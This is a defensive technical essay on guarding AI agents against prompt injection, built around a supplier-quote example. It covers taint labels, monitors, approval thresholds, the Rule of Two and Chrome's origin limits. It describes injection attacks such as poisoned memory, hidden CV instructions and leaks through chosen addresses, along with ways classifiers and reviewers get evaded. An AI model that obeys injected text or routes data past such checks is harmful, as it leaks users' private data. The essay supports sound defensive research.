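| Apollo Research's attacks, after changes | 7% |

The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In the last test, Anthropic improved the classifier mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The improved classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

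Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, and running it costs very little. Suppose a check costs one cent, wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless reads and stops 89% of bad ones. After one untrusted page, the check would be worth running before any read whose leak would cost more than about $39, compared with $1,129 for asking the user with the same h.

But nobody has measured such an h for reads, because auto mode doesn't review them. According to Anthropic, the agent's file reads skip the classifier and are left out of the record it receives. The user gets one prompt when Claude's file tools first read something outside the working folders, and can respond by allowing all such reads from then on. If the bank statements are in the working folder, the agent can open them without a prompt, and the protection comes later, when the agent tries to send something.

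That later check could well stop the leak to the supplier. Auto mode's default rules forbid putting sensitive details in a message unless the user has authorised sharing those details with that recipient. If the reply states the bank balance plainly, the classifier can compare it with the user's request, in which the user never mentioned revealing it. This check is more specific than any question put to the user before the read could be.

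An attacker can make the leak harder to see, though, by having the agent run a script that sends the data, so that the command itself looks ordinary. Wu and colleagues tested Claude Code's auto mode on 682 coding tasks, but they used other companies' models as both agent and classifier, so the rates don't apply to Anthropic's own models. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks, compared with 19.7% when the same agent ran without any approval in a different harness. When the harm was inside a program that the user had asked the agent to run, the rates were 62.7% with auto mode and 71.6% without approval. The researchers then kept Claude Code and both models but replaced the built-in check with one that used reports from trial runs. Harm fell to 10.0% overall and 6.9% when it was inside a requested program. The built-in classifier's failures evidently came more from missing information than from poor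 judgement. Trial runs can also miss harm, because a program that detects the test can delay the harm until the test is over.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. A classifier might similarly treat a request to find out what the company can afford as permission to discuss its finances with the supplier. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) leaves open what it means for a user to authorise an action, particularly in tasks that run for hours or days.

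Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved because only the user knows some of the relevant facts and no model can infer them, and because an attacker may be able to manipulate the model that judges whether an action is safe. They also point out that none of the 21 products they examined relied on such a model alone. That last argument has been somewhat weaker since August, when Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code.

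Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have differed in other ways because users chose their own mode. The result still favours auto mode over manual approval as people actually practise it, but it doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer. Anthropic says switching is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action. Claude Code still starts in manual mode by default in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

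For private data, the sensible arrangement is to let a classifier check routine actions and outgoing messages, and to ask the user only about the few reads where the user has information that the classifier lacks. Claude Code already supports part of this, because a rule that requires asking the user still applies in auto mode. A company could write such a rule for the tool that opens its accounts, but the harness would then ask in every session, even those with no untrusted text. Anthropic also lets developers attach notes to a tool's results, which the classifier treats as information from the application. A note could identify an email's sender as unknown without exposing the classifier to the email's text. The harness needs a reliable record of what the agent has read during the session to write that note, or to ask only when outside text is present.

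## How a system records that a session has read untrusted text

The harness can keep this record because every tool result passes through it on the way to the model. The usual method is information-flow control, which computer scientists began to develop in the 1970s. The harness attaches a label to each piece of data and applies a fixed rule to label anything made from it. This calculation doesn't use a model, so an injected instruction can't change a label.

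### Labels and how they combine

A label has two parts. The integrity part records how trusted the data is, which depends on whether an outsider could have written or altered it, and the confidentiality part records who may read it. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter value of each part.

The simplest scheme for trust has two levels, trusted and untrusted, and a combination is trusted only if everything in it is. For confidentiality, the label can be a set of permitted readers. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of one document that A, B and C may read and another that B, C and D may read. A has no right to the second document and D has none to the first, so only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

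{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for the join, the least strict label that is at least as strict as both original labels. A trust label can also be the set of everyone who could have written the data. The join is then the union of the two sets, because anyone in either set may have contributed to the combined text.

Dorothy Denning set out this approach in her 1976 paper *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. In a lattice, some labels can't be ranked against each other, but any two have a join. For example, neither {A, B} nor {B, C} is stricter than the other, and their join is {B}. Kenneth Biba's low-water-mark policy, also from the 1970s, applies the idea to a running program, whose level of trust falls to that of the least trusted data it has read and doesn't rise again. An agent session follows Biba's policy if it becomes untrusted when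 it reads its first web page and stays untrusted.

### The supplier quotes, message by message

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built these labels into an agent system called FIDES. Its planner is the part of the harness that chooses between calling the model, running a tool and returning the answer. In the basic version, the planner keeps the conversation history and a single label for all of it. The system prompt and the user's request normally start out trusted and readable by anyone.

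Each time a message arrives, the planner adds it to the history, joins its label to the history's label, and sends the history to the model. Nobody can tell which parts of the history the model used, so the response gets the whole history's label. If the response is a tool call, the call and its arguments get that label, and the harness checks them against a security policy before running the tool. The result's label is the join of the call's label, the arguments' labels and the labels of any data the tool read. The planner adds the result to the history, and the loop starts again.

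In the supplier example, suppose the user and the company's accountant may both read the bank statements. The permitted readers of the emailed quote are its sender and recipient, as Costa and colleagues suggest for labelling emails.

| Added to the session | Label at its source | Label of the session afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted; anyone | Trusted; anyone |
| First supplier's web page | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; anyone |
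| Second supplier's web page | Untrusted; anyone | Untrusted; anyone |
| Third supplier's email | Untrusted; user and third supplier | Untrusted; user and third supplier |
| Bank statements | Trusted; user and accountant | Untrusted; user only |

The system marks the bank statements as untrusted, although no outsider wrote them, because the request to open them came from a model that had read outsiders' text. In the last row, the user is also the only permitted reader, so a rule that compares recipients with permitted readers would block any reply to a supplier. That rule would already block a message to the first supplier one row earlier, because the context by then held the third supplier's price.

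If the harness shortens a long history, as Codex does, the shorter version keeps the full history's label, because the model that wrote it had read the full history. Otherwise a session could lose its taint when its history is shortened.

### The order of the reads

A join gives the same result in any order. If the assistant opens the bank statements first and reads the three quotes afterwards, the session still ends up untrusted and readable only by the user. But the order may change which questions the user is asked.

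In the worked example, a clean session has an ask threshold of $1.12 million, so the assistant opens the $10,000 statements without asking the user. It then fetches a supplier's page. A harness that requires approval only before private reads lets this through, because the page isn't private. If the assistant had fetched the page first, the threshold would have dropped to $1,129, and the harness would have prompted the user before letting the assistant open the statements. The user is asked in only one of these sessions, although both hold the same text and carry nearly the same risk.

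The harness should therefore ask the user before any read that would bring private data and untrusted text together. If the session already holds private data, that is the next untrusted read. The same formula applies, where L is the loss if the data already in the context leaked and B is the value of reading the page. Since $10,000 is well above $1,129, the harness should ask before the assistant reads the page. The user could then have a fresh session read the page and copy the price into the original session.

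One advantage of this order is that the assistant requested the page before any outsider could have steered it, so the request is not evidence of a hijack. If the assistant requested the statements after reading the page, that request would be evidence of one.

The harness may be unable to predict whether a call will bring in outside text, since a search of the company's own files might return a document that a supplier wrote. The harness can run the search, check the label on the result, and request approval before adding it to the context.

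### Where labels come from

The calculation is only as accurate as the labels on the original data. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) labels the system's own configuration and tool descriptions as trusted by default, and external information as untrusted. Costa and colleagues also trust tool descriptions. This trust is reasonable for tools the company wrote itself, but not for a tool it downloaded from a stranger, because the model reads that tool's description too.

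Web pages are untrusted by default, but the harness can also label text with the web origin it came from, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests. A signature can prove that origin, but the signed text may still be unsafe, so the paper warns against trusting it automatically.

Many companies already have labels for email and documents. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues point out in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (2024) that corporate mail servers mark outside messages as external, and that Google Workspace and Microsoft SharePoint let organisations classify documents. Mail servers can also authenticate a sender's address, so the harness can trust the address while still treating the body as untrusted.

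An email from an internal address may contain untrusted text, because an employee may have forwarded a supplier's message. Text the user enters can be untrusted too. In Anthropic's security exercise, an employee ran a prompt that had arrived by email, and a harness that treats all user input as trusted would have mislabelled it. Document classifications usually cover who may read a file, whereas trust depends on who could edit it. If the company shares a contract with a supplier for comments, the supplier could have written some of the text.

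For each tool, developers can write a single wrapper that labels every field of the output. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving any unlabelled document the strictest label. This is safe, but at a company with poorly labelled files, almost everything agents read would count as untrusted.

Stored memory loses its label unless the harness saves the label with it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the app's memories. The app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. If each memory had kept the label of the session that wrote it, any later session that loaded the planted instructions would have become untrusted. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, stores labels this way.

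Messages from other agents need the same treatment. If a research agent reads fifty websites and reports that the third supplier is cheapest, that report is untrusted, even though no supplier wrote it.

Labels should be based on records of where data came from, because a model's judgment of what is sensitive can be manipulated. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) got agents to disclose private information by inviting them to fill in their part of a shared document. The invitation didn't look like a request for information. Ownership labels based on provenance, combined with a check outside the agent's context, cut the leak rate for this attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. They didn't test prompt injection, so the results support this way of assigning labels but don't show how well it works against hidden instructions.

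### Two levels of trust or more

With only two levels, the system records a manufacturer's price list and an email from an unknown sender the same way, even though they differ in the formula's value for a, the chance that the text contains an attack. The worked example sets a at 2%. If a were 0.1% for an established manufacturer's own site, the ask threshold after reading one of its pages would be about $22,000 instead of $1,129. With an intermediate level for such sites, the assistant could then open the $10,000 bank statements without asking.

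The planner could use more than two trust levels, since it needs only labels that have joins. But two levels are easier to assign correctly, because with more, somebody has to decide which sites belong in the middle. Attackers would also gain from getting their text onto one of those sites, perhaps through a product review.

A label with any fixed number of levels also can't record how many untrusted texts a session has read. Joining untrusted to untrusted gives untrusted, so a session that has read fifty emails has the same label as a session that has read one. In the worked example, the ask threshold is $29 after fifty emails and $1,129 after one. The harness therefore needs a list of the session's sources as well as a level. It also needs the list to tell the user which outsiders' text the assistant has read. A two-level label is enough for a fixed rule, such as closing all outbound channels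 after the first untrusted read, but a moving threshold should use the list.

### When everything is tainted

This method's main weakness is that the label only ever gets stricter. The supplier session becomes untrusted at its first tool result, and everything the model writes from then on is untrusted too. An office assistant that begins each session by checking the inbox will make every session untrusted within a minute. The label then no longer separates risky sessions from safe ones. Siddiqui and colleagues call this label creep, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls it label explosion.

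Costa and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, to measure how much an agent is hindered by policies that block certain tool calls based on their labels. They ran the basic planner on OpenAI's GPT-4o with and without these policies.

| Setting | Tasks completed without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% |
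| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% |

Travel avoided this problem because many of its tools could run in an untrusted session as long as no data went to the wrong reader. Banking did badly partly because many of its tasks involve reading a file and following the instructions in it. Unnecessary reads can also taint a session. In one Slack task, an agent listed all the channels even though the user had named the one it needed, and reading the list lowered the session's level of trust.

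In return, the checks stopped every attack, while the basic planner without them allowed 152 injections. Some of that success comes from the labelling, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will choose.

FIDES blocked these calls, but a harness could ask the user to approve them instead. Roughly six in ten banking tasks would then need at least one additional approval. In Anthropic's study, people who had already answered fifty prompts caught only about 5% of dangerous commands, so if a label triggers a prompt in most sessions, the prompts soon provide little protection.

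### Tracing which inputs mattered

The basic planner treats everything in the context as having influenced the model's response. If the harness could determine that a web page had no influence on a response, it could leave the page's label off that response. FIDES can also hide untrusted results from the model so that the session's label doesn't rise. Several research groups have instead tried to make the labels more precise.

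Siddiqui and colleagues label an answer by running the model again with only the trusted documents and measuring how probable the original answer remains. If it is almost as probable as before, the system generates a new answer from the trusted documents alone and labels it trusted. In over 85% of cases in tests on agent conversations, this method gave a more permissive label than asking a model to predict the label. It found exactly the right label in at least 75% of cases on each of the three datasets.

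This method makes the label only slightly less certain, because the prompt that produced the final answer did not include the untrusted text. It takes extra computation, and the new answer may be slightly worse. It also doesn't help when the answer depends on the untrusted text, such as a comparison of three quotes.

Other methods estimate influence without generating a new answer, so they can be wrong. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use attention, the mechanism by which a language model passes information from one part of a text to another. They proved that a small change in an input can affect the output only through the attention the model pays to it. But a model can attend to text without using it, and faint attention doesn't rule out influence, so they trained their tool on labelled examples and set it to miss about 1% of true influences. At that setting, it correctly ruled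 out 43.9% to 65.6% of inputs with no influence. In an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack in the test got past a rule that blocked untrusted actions.

When a tool with a 1% miss rate clears a source, the system should raise the ask threshold only part of the way. In the software that Xu and colleagues studied, 12–14% of inputs had no influence on the output. Suppose the figure is 13%, and the tool clears half of those inputs and wrongly clears 1% of the rest. It then clears about 7.4% of all inputs. Text that has taken control of the model does influence the output, so the tool clears it 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a cleared page is about one seventh as likely as before to have hijacked the session. In the worked example, the threshold rises from $1,129 to about $8,200, so the assistant should still ask about the $10,000 statements. Clearing a page would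 be stronger evidence in a long session full of irrelevant text, but weaker against a skilled attacker, because the 1% is an average that assumes new cases resemble the training and calibration examples, and attackers can write text that doesn't.

In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) replace the yes-or-no mark with a quantity. They calculate, in bits, how much the model's output would shift if its internal representation of a passage changed slightly. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the agent does so. The instruction contributes 82 bits to the recommendation, the company's hiring criteria 27, and the remaining text 16. The researchers can make the measurement on a model up to 200 times smaller than the one in use, which helps with closed models, whose internals outsiders can't access.

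The mathematical guarantee covers only small changes around the actual prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that this kind of signal nearly vanishes when the model is almost certain of its output, even if the passage in question determined that output. For one small model, Qwen3-8B, about one output in five was that certain. A harness would also need a limit on the number of bits, and a low limit isn't always safe, because the choice of whether to open the bank statements is only one bit.

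NeuroTaint, the tool presented in *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), instead examines a session's log after the session ends. It looks for wording or meaning that passed from an untrusted source into an action such as sending an email. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a model whether the agent would still have taken the action. This second check is for cases where outside text determines the action without appearing in it. NeuroTaint also saves labels with stored memories. In one test scenario, an agent stores a confidential revenue forecast, and three days later another session copies it into a report.

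The researchers wrote 400 scenarios, half of which contained a real influence. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms, while the researchers' version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106. This comparison probably understates FIDES, whose basic planner taints everything that follows an untrusted read in the same session. The researchers' version raised no alarms at all on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. Its false alarms are easier to believe, since over-tainting would produce them. NeuroTaint works on finished sessions, so it can explain a leak but can't prevent it.

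The more precisely a harness tracks copied content, the more easily it can miss influence that involves no copying. Suppose the assistant opens the bank statements only if the third quote is the lowest. The request to open them contains none of the supplier's text, yet the supplier's price caused it. *SPA* handles this in written plans by giving every step inside a condition the label of the data in the condition. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of agent programs, warns that leaks of this kind can be made efficient. ZombieAgent leaked data this way, through the choice of which address to open. Costa and colleagues say that their guarantee covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls.

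All these methods trace what influenced an output the model has already produced, so they can't clear a session before the agent reads private data. Even if one of them establishes that the assistant's request for the bank statements came entirely from the user's instructions, an instruction in the supplier's email could still affect the later reply, so the session has to stay labeled untrusted. Tracing is more useful for the reply itself. If the harness can reproduce the reply from a context without the bank statements, the reply can't reveal the balance unless the balance also appears elsewhere in that context.

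## Rules that decide whether to read, ask or refuse

When the assistant tries to open the bank statements, the harness needs a rule for how to respond, based on its record of what the assistant has read in the session. Computer scientists wrote such rules long before language-model agents existed.

### Older rules that depend on history

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Fred Schneider, 2000) describes monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it just before it breaks a rule. Its first example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor starts in a state that allows every action. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently to a second state that allows everything except sending.

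An agent needs a slightly larger monitor, because the danger comes from private data and untrusted text together. Four states are enough: the session has read only untrusted text, only private data, both, or neither. The agent may send unless the session has read both.

Schneider also showed that such a monitor can't determine whether information flowed from one place to another, such as from the bank statements into an email. That depends on what the email would have contained if the statements had been different, and the monitor observes only the current run. It can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, which also stops some harmless runs. For example, "no send after file read" would stop the assistant from emailing a supplier a thank-you note after reading any file.

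The rule also fails if the monitor doesn't recognise every way of sending data. Schneider warns that some may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The pull request in the GitHub case and the image links in Copilot Cowork were both ways of sending data, although neither looked like a message to a stranger.

The Chinese Wall policy restricts reading instead. Brewer and Nash's 1989 paper, *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, formalised a rule that had the force of law for British financial firms. A market analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitors. The model groups files by company, and companies by line of business. A new analyst may open any company's files. After opening those of Oil Company A, the analyst may still open a bank's, but never those of Oil Company B. The system keeps a table of who has opened what and checks each request against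 it. Access therefore depends on which files the analyst has already opened, whereas in the military model that dominated computer security at the time, it depended on a person's clearance and a file's classification.

A company could apply the policy to agents by treating untrusted text and private data as two competitors. A session may open either, but then it can't open the other. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest group of competitors. By the same reasoning, the supplier comparison needs at least two sessions, one for the quotes and one for the bank statements. They also warn against counting one person's programs as separate people, because an analyst could then use different programs to open both companies' files. A new agent session starts with an empty context, so it can count as a new person unless it shares memory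 with the old one.

Restricting reads alone does not prevent leaks. Suppose one analyst may read the files of Oil Company A and a bank, and another may read those of Oil Company B and the same bank. If the first copies Oil Company A's figures into the bank's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid analysts to write to one company's files if they can read another's confidential data. Capozucca, Cristiá and colleagues (2024) point out that write access can be revoked in this model, and that the original paper's notion of write access can be interpreted in several ways. An agent that loses access to email when it opens the bank statements has its write access revoked in much the same way.

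### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two applies the idea to all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Its properties are:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Property C covers more than sending data out, because deleting a file also counts. An agent that needs all three properties in one session is not allowed to work autonomously. Someone has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable way to validate them. Meta presents the rule as necessary only until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

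In Meta's examples, developers restrict the property the task needs least. A travel assistant needs the web and the user's personal details, so it asks for confirmation before every booking and doesn't visit URLs it has constructed itself. A research assistant has to browse freely and fill in forms, so it runs in a browser with no logged-in accounts. A coding agent that changes a company's internal systems reads only material that has passed a filter based on who wrote it. People review anything the filter may have excluded by mistake.

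Taken literally, the rule would require constant supervision of the supplier assistant, since it can browse, read company files and send email. Meta relaxes the rule by letting an agent's configuration change during a session. An agent can start with web access and communication (A and C), then gain access to internal systems (B) if it gives up communication. Meta calls this a one-way switch. It doesn't give the details, but says a safe switch must prevent an attack from completing the path from A to B to C.

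Of the six possible switches between pairs of properties, only the two that give up C are safe by that test. An agent that goes from A and C to A and B can no longer send data out by the time it opens private data. An agent that goes from B and C to A and B can no longer do so by the time it reads a stranger's text. Giving up A or B doesn't help, because whatever the agent has already read stays in its context. The supplier assistant could therefore collect all three quotes, lose its email and web access, and then open the bank statements. The user would have to send the reply.

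Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address the agent's own mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in its answers, and that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta also acknowledges that the rule is a poor fit for some useful work, such as background tasks, because interrupting a person would be disruptive or ineffective.

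The rule also doesn't distinguish between more and less sensitive private data. Supplier contracts and payroll records both count, although a payroll leak would cost the company in the running example 2,000 times as much. The rule doesn't specify when the supervisor should step in, either. In Meta's examples, it is usually just before the action, as when a person checks Email-Bot's draft before it goes out.

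### Trusted action and permitted flow

Microsoft's FIDES also allows the read and checks the action instead. Costa and colleagues gave it two policies, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls trusted action and permitted flow. Both use the labels that the harness attaches to data. Trusted action allows a tool call only if the agent decided on it in a context free of untrusted text. Permitted flow allows a call to send data only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

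Kolluri and colleagues apply the policies according to what a tool does. Tools without consequences, such as one that opens a file, always run. Tools with consequences must satisfy the trusted action policy, except that tools that send data can satisfy either policy. If only trusted text led to the send, the harness can treat the sharing as intended by the user, even if the recipient had no prior right to the data. If untrusted text was present, the data can go only to people who were already entitled to it.

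Permitted flow doesn't stop an injection from taking control of the assistant. A hijacked assistant could still email the third supplier, but it couldn't send anything the supplier wasn't allowed to read. Costa and colleagues note that a harness can require both policies for a stronger guarantee. It would then stop a session from sending anything once it had read untrusted text.

In the supplier example, the session is untrusted once the assistant has read all three quotes, so any message it sends has to satisfy permitted flow. The assistant may write to the third supplier without asking, because that supplier is entitled to everything in the context, but it may not write to the first. It can then open the bank statements without asking. After that, a reply to any supplier fails both policies, so the harness has to block it or ask the user. Even fetching another page from a supplier's site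 fails, since the web address could carry data to whoever runs the site. If the assistant has nothing more to send or fetch, the user doesn't have to answer any questions.

Kolluri and colleagues observe that products such as GitHub Copilot Chat let read-only calls through and ask the user to approve the rest. With labels, the harness can skip the question when a call satisfies its policy. On the AgentDojo benchmark, even a basic version of this arrangement cut the number of approvals by up to a third without lowering the share of tasks completed. The researchers counted approvals only in successful runs without attacks and assumed that the user would grant each one.

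With policy checks on, no attack in AgentDojo broke the FIDES policies, but the benchmark still scored some attacks as successful. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases by hand. In some, the harness had blocked the call. In others, the attacker had obtained something the policies allow, such as a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing confidential, or had altered some text without changing what the agent did.

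### Checking the read or the send

With the ask threshold, the agent asks the user before reading private data, whereas with FIDES it would ask before sending data. There are good arguments for both.

A read alone gives a stranger nothing, and many reads never lead to a send, so asking the user before those reads wastes their attention. Before a send, the harness can also show the user the recipient and the exact text. A user can spot a bank balance in an email to a supplier, but has no such clue when the assistant merely asks to open the statements. Kolluri and colleagues use a similar argument. They let users declare a piece of untrusted text trustworthy but not release private data in general, because whether sharing is appropriate depends heavily on the situation. They prefer approval of each call. OpenAI likewise advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect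 they limit.

The same OpenAI guide gives a reason for checking reads as well. It describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring someone to approve each reply limits what the agent can send, but it doesn't undo the read of a sensitive record or block other ways for the data to leave. OpenAI therefore advises limiting both the data an agent can reach and the actions it can take. It suggests judging a deployment by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome the agent can cause before someone or something else has to make another decision.

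If the harness checks only sends, overlooking one way to send data out could leak all the private data the agent has read. Schneider's warning applies to reads too, since a read check has to recognise every way of reading a file, but that list is usually easier to complete. A company knows where it keeps its payroll records and can guard them there, whereas any new tool or update can add another way to send data out. FIDES also can't stop an observer from inferring a little from the order of an agent's calls, but an agent that never opened the bank statements can't leak them that way.

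The expected-cost formula gives a way to estimate how much a read check adds. If a send check stops a share s of leaks, the remaining chance of a leak is q(1 − s), and the ask threshold becomes

L > B + c/(q(1 − s)h)

In the worked example, q is about 0.003 after three quotes with the exits open, and the assistant should ask before any read whose leak would cost more than $380. A send check that stops 89% of leaks raises that threshold to about $3,400. The assistant can then open the contracts, whose leak would cost $1,000, without asking, but should still ask before opening the bank statements, whose leak would cost $10,000. If half the leaks would use exits that the send check doesn't cover, the threshold is about $680, and the assistant should ask before opening either.

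These figures assume that the user catches leaks the send check misses as often as any others. That is optimistic, because leaks that get past one check are probably the hardest to notice. If the user catches only 13.6% of the leaks the send check misses, asking isn't worthwhile, however sensitive the file is. The assistant should then open a file without asking if a leak would cost less than about $15,000, and otherwise refuse.

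A read check is therefore most useful when the harness can't inspect every exit, for example because the agent runs scripts with network access. It also helps when the secret is short enough to leak through which web addresses the agent visits, when a later session could get the data from memory, or when a leak would be so damaging that even a few missed sends matter. It also makes sense to ask when the user's task doesn't explain the request. If the session has no exits and can't gain any, a read check adds almost no protection.

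Schneider showed that two monitors working together enforce both of their rules, so adding one never weakens the other. But each question about a harmless read makes users a little less likely to study the next question, which may be about a harmful send. It is better to have a program check every send and to ask the user before a read only when the data is in a high tier or the ways data can leave are hard to check.

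### A simulation of a moving threshold

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an action threshold that falls when an agent reads untrusted text during a session. They gave each tool with side effects a severity out of ten. Writing a file scores 3, sending an email 5, deleting a file 7, running a command 8, and changing an industrial control setting 9. Sending out confidential data scores 10 whichever tool does it. Tools that only read have no severity, so the simulated agent never needs approval to open a file.

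The strict monitor first checks every action and allows only those that belong to the user's task. The user must then approve any remaining action at or above a certain severity. In the following table, harm is the average severity of the worst unauthorised action that a fully compromised model carries out. The last column counts questions in harmless tasks.

| Asks in a clean session | Asks after untrusted text | Harm (0–10) | Questions per task |
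|---|---|---|---|
| From severity 8 | From severity 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| From severity 8 | From severity 5 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| From severity 8 | From severity 3 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| From severity 3 | From severity 3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| From severity 10 | From severity 3 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

Lowering the threshold from 8 to 5 adds questions but prevents no harm. Harm is prevented only at 3, because the attacks that get past this monitor misuse permitted, low-severity tools, for example to write a false report. A moving threshold helps only if it falls far enough to cover the attacks that the other controls let through.

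The table also supports moving the threshold instead of keeping it low all the time. Asking from severity 3 in every session takes 0.93 questions per task, compared with 0.56 if the agent asks from 3 only after reading untrusted text. Harm was 0.26 with the fixed threshold and 0.21 with the moving one, but that difference is too small to interpret, because the researchers' main experiment also used thresholds of 8 and 3 and gave a harm of 0.26.

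All of these results depend on an invented reviewer who catches 90% of bad actions when fresh, and less as the number of questions grows. At 0.56 questions per task, the assumed formula gives a catch rate of about 75% for an attacker's first request and 36% after ten earlier requests. Even 36% is well above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among professional testers, so a real reviewer would probably prevent less harm. When the researchers varied the effects of fatigue and repeated requests, harm ranged from 0.11 with neither to 0.39 with both at their strongest.

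Without the monitor, the compromised model carried out a severe action in every episode. Even when the researchers removed both fatigue and the effect of repeated requests, it succeeded in 92.6% of episodes. A reviewer who misses one bad request in ten will miss at least one of 25 about 93% of the time. Capping the number of requests limits this. If the harness lets the agent ask once per episode and denies everything after that, severe actions occur in 17.3% of episodes. That rises to 37.4% with two requests and 97.8% with eight. With the strict monitor in place, a cap of one request reduced harm from 0.24 to 0.04 and lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by about half a percentage point. A harness that asks before reads could use a similar cap to prevent a hijacked agent from asking for the bank statements until the user gives in.

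The researchers also tested what happens when taint tracking fails and the harness wrongly records every session as clean. With the strict monitor, harm rose back to 0.69, the same as if the threshold had never been lowered. With a weaker monitor, which checked only the details of each call, severe actions occurred in 7.7% of episodes under the setting in the last row of the table, which saves questions by asking about almost nothing in clean sessions. The rate was 1.7% when the clean-session threshold was 8. A company shouldn't stop asking about payroll records in clean sessions just because it trusts its record of what each session has read.

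In a separate experiment, the researchers ran the same 13 tasks with two real models, small open-weight versions of Qwen2.5. With the strict monitor in place, the smaller model attempted the attacker's action in 64% of 156 attacks and the larger in 84%. The monitor let through 2 attacks on the smaller model and 12 on the larger, all in one task in which the agent wrote a false report about a pressure reading. The smaller model completed 71% of harmless tasks with the monitor and 50% without any defence, because the monitor blocked many of the model's own mistakes. These tests support strict limits on actions, but they did not include a human reviewer or a threshold that responds to taint. The attacks were fixed in advance, and neither model is comparable to a leading one.

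### Chrome's limits on what its agent may read

Google limits what the agent built into its Chrome browser can read. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains the design, which extends a basic rule of web security. Browsers normally prevent each website, or more precisely each origin, from reading another's content. An agent that can visit any site where the user is logged in could carry data from one site to another.

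Chrome therefore gives each session two sets of origins. The agent may read from both sets, but may act only on origins in the second, for example by clicking and typing. When the model proposes a site, a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant to the task. This function never receives web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions directly. The browser doesn't show the agent content from origins outside the two sets, including advertisements embedded in a page the agent is reading. Data the agent has read can go only to origins in the second set.

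If the agent were comparing suppliers' websites, a request to visit the user's bank would have to pass two checks. The gating function would first have to classify the bank's site as relevant to the task. Chrome would then ask the user to confirm, as it does before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. Chrome uses a fixed list of these sites, so no model decides when to ask. This read check is based on sensitivity and applies whether or not the session has read untrusted text. That distinction makes little difference for a browsing agent, which has almost always read some.

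Chrome also checks what the agent sends. The agent may open a URL that the model wrote only if that URL is a known public one. The agent also tries to get permission before making a purchase, sending a message or taking a similar step.

The origin sets limit leaks but don't rule them out. If a task involves both the bank's site and a form on a supplier's site, the rule allows data to move from one to the other. A webmail site is a single origin but holds both private messages and text from strangers. Unlike the full design, the first version of the system tracked only the set of origins on which the agent may act.

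*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) reports independent tests of seven browsers with AI agents, conducted in January and February 2026. In the attack it considers, a malicious page embeds content from another site and tells the agent to copy it into a form. The researchers carried out the whole attack only on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, but found that Chrome with Gemini also met the preconditions, so the separation between sites might not have contained a successful injection there. Google acknowledged the report and may have changed the browser since.

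### A decision table for the supplier quotes

The next table applies the expected-cost formula to the four kinds of company data. It uses the invented figures from the worked example, in which a read is worth $5 and a question costs $1 and stops 89% of bad reads. "Exits closed" means the company can justify setting x at 0.2% or lower. "Sends checked" means the exits are open but a check stops 89% of leaks.

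| Data (loss if leaked) | Clean session, exits open or closed | Quotes read, exits closed | Quotes read, sends checked | Quotes read, exits open and unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price lists ($0) | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Supplier contracts ($1,000) | Read | Read | Read | Ask |
| Bank statements ($10,000) | Read | Read | Ask | Ask |
| Payroll records ($2 million) | Ask | Ask | Refuse | Refuse |
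| *Ask from* | $1.12 million | $86,600 | $3,400 | $380 |
| *Refuse from* | $36.4 million | $2.8 million | $110,000 | $12,100 |

The price lists are already public, so a question about them would cost the user time and protect nothing.
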